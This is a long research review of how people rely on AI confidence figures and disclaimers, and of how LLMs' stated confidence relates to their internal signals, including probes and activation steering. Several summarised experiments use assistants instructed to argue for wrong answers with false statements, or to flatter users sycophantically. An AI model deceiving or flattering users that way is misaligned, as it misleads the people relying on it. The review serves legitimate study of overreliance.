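Some systems do state their confidence as a number, which raises the question of whether users can tell when that number is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The researchers had programmed the suggestions and percentages in advance rather than using a language model, so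 the experiment is about numerical confidence in general.

The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group (underconfident), 70% in another (well calibrated) and 80% in a third (overconfident).

In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photos with an AI, without learning the correct answers. The researchers then asked them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26.2% of people with the overconfident AI and 28.6% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the AI was well calibrated.

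In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people at the start which kind of AI they had. They also gave feedback after each practice photo and showed the AI's overall score at the end. Of these participants, 73.8% identified the overconfident AI and 76.2% the underconfident one. These rates overstate how well people can detect over- or underconfidence on their own, since the researchers had already told them the answer. About a quarter of participants either missed the message or didn't believe it.

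Ten photos are too few to reveal a 10-point error, even to someone who knows all the answers, so the first group's failure was not due to carelessness either. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about a third of sets of ten photos.

### Telling people about overconfidence exchanged one error for another

Both experiments continued with 30 more photos, without feedback. The table shows what people did, by the AI's average stated confidence.

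| | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told about calibration** | | | |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Did not switch to a right suggestion | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Trust in its predictions (1–7) | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| **Told about calibration** | | | |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
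| Did not switch to a right suggestion | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Trust in its predictions (1–7) | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |

The rows for people who did not switch to a correct suggestion appear to include photos where they already agreed with the AI, so the differences between groups are more informative than the high percentages.

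Among people who had no information about calibration, the overconfident AI caused more overreliance and the underconfident one more underreliance. People gained roughly 5 points less from the help of either one than from a calibrated AI, although the suggestions were equally good.

Telling people about the overconfidence reduced how often they switched to wrong suggestions, from 41.3% to 31.6%. But they also passed up more right ones, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly (7.2 and 8.0 points). Their trust in the AI's predictions also fell, even though they were as accurate as before. When the AI was underconfident, telling people so lowered their trust without significantly changing what they did.

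The wording of the message may be partly to blame. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so anyone who used the example as a guide would have corrected too far. A more precise message, such as "when this system shows 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time", might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

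### People learn to correct the figures if they see the outcomes

With more practice and immediate feedback, people can correct for a miscalibrated AI themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 answers from an AI. In each round, participants watched colored dots for one second. The AI then named the most common color and gave its confidence, and participants said whether it was right and immediately found out. The dots were actually split equally among the colors, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

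The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, participants correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Over the same period, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Participants with underconfident or well-calibrated AIs ended up at about the same level.

A fourth group had an AI whose confidence was higher when it was wrong. They improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

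The researchers described the learning with an equation that links the AI's stated confidence $c$ to the chance $v$ that a person gives it of being right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general willingness to trust the AI, and $w$ is how strongly the stated figure affects them. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to how far $v$ was from the outcome. With the average values for the overconfident AI, a new participant would read a stated confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and after 50 rounds would read it as about 32%. Participants had learned to lower the figure, but 32% was still too high, since this AI was almost always wrong when its stated confidence was 60%.

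The task was much easier than using a real assistant. The AI's confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. Language models' confidence is a far weaker guide, so users would need many more examples to learn what it means. Users also rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One team correctly answered "nitrogen" and kept that answer after one AI agreed with 87% confidence and the other chose "carbon" with 93%.

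When the humans and the AI disagreed during the tournaments, using confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance. Even so, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and they missed a chance to adopt a right one 3.9% of the time. These players knew a lot themselves, and they saw how the AI systems performed as the games went on. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the rate of underreliance rose to 64.5%.

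### An assistant that was wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without feedback. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then received advice on five of the questions and could change their answers.

On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a fifth question that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Some students had a text conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Others saw one line naming one answer as correct. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students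 switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who never saw the correct answers did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. It persuaded 48% of them in conversation, while the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38%, and the difference was not significant. When students saw the correct answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21%.

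Feedback also made students more likely to follow a wrong answer from an assistant with a good record. When an assistant erred after four right answers, it persuaded 67% of students who knew its record and 38% of those who didn't. Feedback on past answers can show users how often an assistant errs, but to avoid a particular error, they need some sign that the answer is doubtful.

The conversations were also more persuasive than the one-line hints (42% compared with 17% overall). This fits the finding that longer explanations raise confidence, although conversations and hints differ in more than length.

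People were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student had answered with little confidence, and the assistant's answer to it was wrong about half the time. Students who had seen the assistant get four questions in a row wrong still accepted its answer 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The second experiment was the same but without feedback, and the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 90% of students, while the one with a terrible record persuaded 89%.

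Students' own knowledge gave them some protection, but only if they were confident in it. Across all four experiments, when people were 90% sure of their original answer, an assistant arguing for the truth had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. When people were 50% sure, the advantage was about 1 point. People are most likely to ask an assistant about the questions they are unsure of.

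The researchers instructed these assistants to argue for a particular answer and allowed them to make false statements. The experiments show that people need feedback to learn how reliable an assistant is, but because the assistants were not describing their own confidence, they don't show how people would have responded to an honest self-description. Ordinary assistants also don't give wrong answers deliberately, and their occasional errors would probably be harder to learn from than four in a row. On the other hand, Jones and colleagues did not pay students for correct answers, and people with more at stake might be more careful.

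Before the conversations, the students received one general warning in their instructions that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically about what it told them.

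## General warnings that an assistant can be wrong

Commercial chatbots often show all their users a warning like the one those students read. One version of ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Such disclaimers are easy to add, and several experiments have tested whether they reduce overreliance.

### A disclaimer compared with two alternatives

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of discouraging overreliance. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model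 from 2024. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

Four groups of about 100 people saw different versions of the advice:

- The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same text, followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.
- The highlighting group saw red or pink shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
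- The implicit-answer group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer for themselves.

The researchers selected the advice in advance. It was right on half of the LSAT questions, and for the jars it ranged from far too low to far too high.

Like Schemmer and colleagues, they counted only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, which left about seven in eight answers. They compared how often people followed helpful advice, which would have improved their answer, and unhelpful advice, which would not, in an "appropriate reliance ratio":

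$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{share of helpful advice followed}}{\text{share of unhelpful advice followed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often.

### Better reliance on the LSAT questions only

The table shows the LSAT results. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. They show how many of 100 disagreements people would handle well, by following helpful advice or ignoring unhelpful advice, if they behaved as they did in the experiment.

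| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio | Handled well, 50% of advice helpful | Handled well, 90% of advice helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62* | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38%* | 1.35 | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37%* | 1.54 | 60.5 | 58.5 |

Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. People who saw it followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice, although neither change was significant by itself.

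Highlighting and implicit answers reduced overreliance more, but people who saw them also seemed to pass up more good advice. These losses, of 14 and 8 points, were not significant. If these losses are real, both methods do better than plain advice when half of the advice is helpful, but worse when 90% is. The effect of highlighting conflicts with an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, in which shading improbable words made people agree with the AI more often.

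The disclaimer's success may be luck, because the researchers tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and the one significant result had a p-value of 0.04. That result also rests on only two LSAT questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, and none of the three interventions changed accuracy significantly. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, their accuracy would have reached 62.1%.

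On the jars, no intervention improved the ratio significantly. People could move part of the way toward the advice, so the researchers defined reliance in three ways: moving at all, moving more than halfway, or adopting the advice almost completely. With the disclaimer, people adopted 21% of unhelpful advice almost completely, significantly less than the 32% in the control group. They also adopted less of the helpful advice (39% compared with 47%), but not significantly so.

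The ratio's rise from 1.45 to 1.91 may overstate the improvement, since a ratio can rise simply because people follow all advice less. The gap between how often people followed helpful and unhelpful advice hardly changed, from 15 points to 18. On the LSAT questions, it had grown from 10 points to 27.

The other two methods reduced useful reliance most clearly. With implicit answers, people moved toward helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% in the control group. Highlighting reduced how often people adopted helpful advice almost completely, from 47% to 30%. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions tended to reduce useful reliance along with overreliance. The jar estimates support this conclusion better than the LSAT answers do.

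The disclaimer had one other success. People's confidence usually rose when they followed advice on the LSAT questions, but in the disclaimer group it rose less when the advice was unhelpful than when it was helpful. No other group showed a significant difference in that direction.

The study's design limited how much a disclaimer could help. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to use outside sources, so they could only reread the explanation and think again. People also answered on their own before seeing the advice, which may have made all the groups less inclined to accept it.

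### Students with a tutor and students with a diagnosis

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested disclaimers in a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. For bonus marks, 199 students completed an assignment in which they answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. For some randomly chosen students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them.

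The tutor did poorly on this question. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 points out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 with the disclaimer and 0.14 without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

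Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance, but their experiment supports this only weakly. It also could not detect the main drawback, which is that disclaimers may discourage people from making useful revisions. Revising an answer usually made it worse in this experiment, so anything that discouraged revision would have helped. With a better tutor, discouraging revision might have lowered scores.

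Some students also read about the tutor's purpose and restrictions before using it, either in a summary or in the developers' full instructions to the model. Neither version affected scores, but students who read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read an unrelated text, which was appropriate given how often the tutor misled them.

In comments afterward, students asked for citations and easier ways to check answers. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in the tutor's information would be the tutor's fault, not the student's.

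Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw a message, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the diagnosis they had rejected. Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it.

The title is more definite than the result. The confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from cutting the odds of a changed diagnosis by more than half to multiplying them by 2.6. Students in both groups also gave the advice little weight, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Each case fit both diagnoses by design, so the experiment can't show whether changing a diagnosis was a mistake.

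### Labels that warned of flattery

A warning can also name a specific fault. Language models tend to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified.

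Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One group read only that the chatbot was AI. Another read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third read the same warning and a statement that such behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The fourth group saw no banner.

Stating that the chatbot was AI had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the two more explicit labels in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without a label.

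| | Warning about flattery | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

People who saw the explicit labels had a slightly lower opinion of the chatbot, but they were not significantly less convinced that they had been right, nor were they significantly more willing to apologize and make changes.

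Opinion and influence differ less than the title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) was nearly as large as the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), although only the effect on trust was significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for both explicit labels include an effect of that size on people's belief that they were right. The result is clearer for the intention to repair the conflict, at least with the longer warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

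Even so, this warning should have been more useful than "can make mistakes". It told people which way the chatbot would err, and the chatbot's instructions made the warning apply to the whole conversation, so someone who believed the label could have discounted every reassuring reply. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the labels did not significantly reduce. People may also assume that flattery sways others but not themselves. The experiment tested neither explanation.

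### Telling people where a system fails

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organization, such as a hospital, shop or employer. Few studies had examined such chatbots directly, so most of the evidence came from similar tasks. Of the methods reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people about the particular situations in which an AI tends to fail seemed more promising.

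Both conclusions rest on only a few experiments. The evidence on general warnings includes the LSAT experiment, the medical student experiment, and another in which a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. The main support for more specific information is a 2023 study in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

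The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which other researchers often merge. Of the 18 studies it lists, only two examined whether people doubted the AI. A warning might make people suspicious and still fail because they can't check the answer, and most experiments would not show which step failed.

Organizations may hope that a disclaimer will also reduce their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think it offers limited protection. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

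*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to make even a specific warning useful. In the study, 418 UK adults saw the output of an image classifier that scored photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Before judging 15 cases, participants read one of five introductions. The most detailed one contained examples of confident and unconfident predictions, and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

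For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured the gap between these ratings and six indicators of the classifier's actual performance, such as its share of correct predictions. The gap differed significantly between people who had read about the weakness and those with the least information on three of the six indicators for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. There was no reliable effect on answers to a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.

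These differences do not establish that the warning improved anyone's judgment. Ventura and colleagues describe them as inconsistent. The people with the least information had also seen no examples, so the examples could explain the differences. The fairest comparison, with people who saw a confident and an unconfident example but no warning, showed no significant difference.

The particular 15 cases that people saw accounted for roughly 31% to 33% of the variation in how well their case-by-case ratings matched the classifier's performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Ratings did not become better calibrated as people saw more cases, which is unsurprising, since nobody told them which predictions were right. The warning described a real weakness but gave people no way to tell which of the 15 predictions that weakness had affected.

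### Why people may disregard a constant warning

The results may be weak because the same warning on every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so it only makes people follow all advice less. The jar estimates in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* fit this explanation, because people who saw the disclaimer moved less toward the advice on average but were not significantly better at choosing when to follow it.

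The LSAT answers are harder to explain this way, since people who saw the disclaimer followed slightly more of the helpful advice. The disclaimer may have led them to read the argument more critically and judge it for themselves. But they spent about as long on the advice as the control group, so there is no direct evidence that they scrutinized it more.

Users may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues mention it as a reason their result might not last, but their participants saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes, which is too little to test the idea. The medical students may already have been used to ChatGPT's warning, but that is speculation. Alarm fatigue is also a poor explanation for the sycophancy experiment, where at least some people must have noticed the labels, because the labels changed people's opinion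 of the chatbot. A proper test would follow the same users for weeks.

A warning that an assistant can be wrong might increase overreliance if people take it as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports this reaction in a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated, who rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI.

The evidence for this account is very weak. The only example is a paraphrased comment from one participant, who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The published results don't compare trust in texts with and without a disclaimer, which would be the obvious test. They do compare people's ratings of the disclaimer's influence on them, but even people who had seen no disclaimer gave it 3.12 out of 5, so it is unclear what they were rating.

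In the sycophancy experiment, moral trust in the chatbot fell when a warning appeared in a banner above the chat. This is evidence against the idea that admitting a fault makes a chatbot seem more honest, but it isn't decisive either. Because the warning was in a banner, people may have credited the website with honesty rather than the chatbot. A model that admits its limits in its own replies could make a different impression.

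### How often models attach medical disclaimers

If people do tire of warnings, it matters how often they see them. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised the patient to see a medical professional, in some cases only if the symptoms continued or got worse. Fewer than 1% had neither this advice nor a disclaimer. DeepSeek V3 left out both most often, in just over 2% of its replies.

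These figures don't show how common disclaimers are. The study used a five-level scale that ran from no warning, through a general disclaimer, to an urgent referral, and GPT-4o rated each reply by the highest level it reached. A reply that referred the patient to a doctor counted as a referral even if it also said the model was not a doctor. Reis cites an earlier study with a narrower definition, which found disclaimers in only 10.8% to 13.1% of ChatGPT's replies about hepatitis B.

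Disclaimers may also be getting rarer. Reis cites recent research in which some models included them less often than before. The high rate of referrals doesn't rule out such a decline, because a model can stop writing "I am not a doctor" and still tell people to see one. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the study used the developers' interfaces, so it did not count any permanent notice on a chatbot's own website.

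Unlike a disclaimer, the referrals varied with the question. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 34% of the questions as low in urgency, meaning that self-care or a later appointment would be enough. Only 4% to 10% of the replies that urged immediate care, depending on the model, were answers to these questions. But three of the models usually told low-urgency patients to see a professional too, so their ordinary referrals were almost as constant as a disclaimer. Urgent referrals were a better guide to how serious the symptoms were, but a patient could not use them to tell whether the model had explained those symptoms correctly.

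## Whether stated confidence matches what the model computes

To flag its own errors, a model needs some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have this information but don't use it when they state their confidence. They studied three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone can download open-weight models and inspect the numbers they compute.

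### How a probe reads an accuracy estimate

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{a} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{a}$ the estimate. The weights define a direction in the space, and the estimate rises as the activations move in that direction.

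Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained the probe to predict this success rate from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The prompt asked for an answer and did not mention confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated strongly with the success rate (r = 0.80), and on new questions it explained up to 55% of the variation.

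The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will succeed. This doesn't establish that the model uses that information, because the researchers trained the probe to find it using success rates they supplied. The probe may also be detecting hard kinds of question rather than the model's assessment of itself. That difference would matter little to a user who only wants to know which answers to check.

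### How to find and steer stated confidence

The researchers looked for a second direction, one that changes the confidence a model states. They asked each model to rate its chance of solving a problem, without solving it, and added 11 different instructions that pushed the rating up or down. For each question, they averaged the activations from the runs where the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average from the runs where it stated less than 25%. Averaging these differences over all questions gave the confidence direction:

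$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{h}_{q,\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{q,\text{low}}\right)$$

Each comparison stays within one question, so the topic and difficulty cancel out.

The researchers tested whether the direction has any effect by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing its rating, a technique called steering. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% at the strongest negative setting and 99% at the strongest positive one.

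A direction found on mathematics also worked on other subjects, but better in some models than in others. On general-knowledge questions, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating between 4% and 76%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only between 58% and 69%.

### What it means that the directions are nearly orthogonal

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

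Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict stated confidence and compared the direction of its weights with that of the accuracy probe's weights. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Moving the activations along one direction therefore barely changes the reading along the other, so a model's stated confidence can rise with little change in the internal sign that it will fail.

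Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so this finding means that the model's two directions have no special relationship, not that the model actively keeps them apart. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random sets.

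Orthogonal directions can also carry correlated information. For example, the height and weight axes on a graph are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier.

Miao and Ungar found more of a relationship when they used average differences between groups of activations instead of the probes' weights. When they asked the model only for a confidence rating, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When they asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt put the rating first, and they generally read the activations before the model had written anything. The cause may therefore be the instruction to solve the problem rather than the reasoning itself. Either way, the result matters for ordinary use, where models usually give an answer and a confidence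 figure in the same reply.

### Steering one by the other

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the stated confidence for each question:

1. They adjusted the probe's estimates on a separate set of questions, so that an estimate of 40% meant a success rate of about 40%.
2. They tried 41 steering strengths and noted the average confidence that the model stated at each.
3. For a new question, they took the probe's estimate and looked up the strength that would produce that level of confidence on average.
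4. The model rated its confidence with that amount of steering and solved the problem in a separate run without any.

The table shows the results on MATH, in percentage points. The prompting method, SteerConf, collects ratings under cautious and confident instructions and combines them.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, no steering | 14.9 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
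| Calibration error, prompting method | 46.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Calibration error, steered | 3.7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Average gap per question, no steering | 20.2 | 40.0 | 36.9 |
| Average gap per question, steered | 10.5 | 9.3 | 11.8 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction in calibration error, but the figures in the table show a 4.0-fold reduction for Llama, 10.6-fold for Mistral and 3.4-fold for Qwen.

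The steered figure for each question is an average of 50 ratings, and the single rating a user would see could be less accurate. The comparison covers calibration but not discrimination, and the researchers tested the full procedure only on mathematics. A developer with such a probe could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong even when a better estimate is available inside the model.

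### Recalibration corrects the scale but not the order

A much simpler correction needs no access to activations. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four larger models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then showed each model its own answers and had it rate its confidence in them on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

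The researchers used another 1,000 questions to match each confidence rating to the model's actual accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 60% of the answers it calls "almost certain", the corrected value of that rating is 60%. The method, isotonic regression, can give neighboring ratings the same value but never reverses their order.

| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
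| Calibration error, stated | 24.1 points | 26.6 points | 15.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Calibration error, recalibrated | 1.8 points | 0.1 points | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, answer probabilities | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The correction reduced calibration error from 16–27 points to 3.2 or less. Since it only changes what each label means, most of the error must have come from the scale. Kumaran and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that the error was not "a fundamental limitation of the signal".

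However, the drop in calibration error can't show that the ratings were informative. Even if they had been random, the correction would have brought the error close to zero by replacing every rating with the model's average accuracy, as with the assistant that always says "70%". The AUROC stayed at 0.53 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

The last row of the table is better evidence that the models' outputs contained useful information about errors that their stated confidence mostly lacked. In all four models, the probabilities assigned to the answer options separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence ratings did.

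How much information the activations could add to stated confidence seems to depend on the questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on trivia. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.55. Linear probes of its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and position.

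Kumaran and colleagues' probe of the larger Gemma 3 27B did much worse on the multiple-choice questions. It read the model's activations just before the model answered and reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, no higher than the model's answer probabilities did. Cacioli's best probe read the activations at the end of the answer, which may explain part of the difference. But if a model has little internal information about its errors on some kinds of question, better reporting can't make its confidence useful on those questions. Miao and Ungar's conclusion that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit" is therefore too general.

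### Small open models and larger ones

The most extreme overconfidence comes from small models on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 points. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 61 to 78 points, compared with 9 to 50 points for the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

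On four easier tests, the models' stated confidence was often as well calibrated as their answer probabilities, or better. The models seem to have stated high confidence regardless of difficulty, which does little harm to calibration when most answers are right.

Some small models also failed to give a usable confidence figure. With one version of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies in a film-review sentiment task contained a readable one. An evaluation that leaves out replies without a figure can make a model look more dependable than it is.

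Karmakar and Chatterjee found that two common ways of turning answer probabilities into a confidence figure gave calibration errors that differed by 15 points on average. Small differences in calibration error between papers may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

Larger models do not necessarily report their confidence more accurately. GPT-4o, the only commercial model among the four larger ones, had the highest calibration error. Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than Gemma 3 4B's did, though the two models were tested on different questions.

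Models that reason before answering may do somewhat better. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four of them, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Across the study, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, but it reached at most 0.68 in models that answered without reasoning. In four of seven comparisons on the reasoning models, stated confidence also identified errors better than answer probabilities did. One explanation is that a reasoning model has mostly settled on its answer by the time it writes it down, so the probability of the final answer no longer reflects earlier uncertainty.

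### Three accounts of what stated confidence reflects

Three studies led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind give different explanations of where a model's stated confidence comes from, if it isn't a copy of the model's answer probabilities. The explanations conflict less than the studies' titles suggest.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They found that the model computes its confidence in an answer as it finishes writing it, before it reaches the request for a rating. The model stores this information at the line break right after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating.

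The clearest evidence is that the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer fell when the researchers replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence answer. The question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the drop.

In a further test, the researchers blocked the model's access to the line break while it wrote its rating. The rating changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked an unimportant position. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking the unimportant position. This suggests the model was not recomputing its confidence when it wrote the rating.

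The probabilities of the words in the answer explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations where the model begins its answer had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was less accurate than the average word probability in this experiment, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

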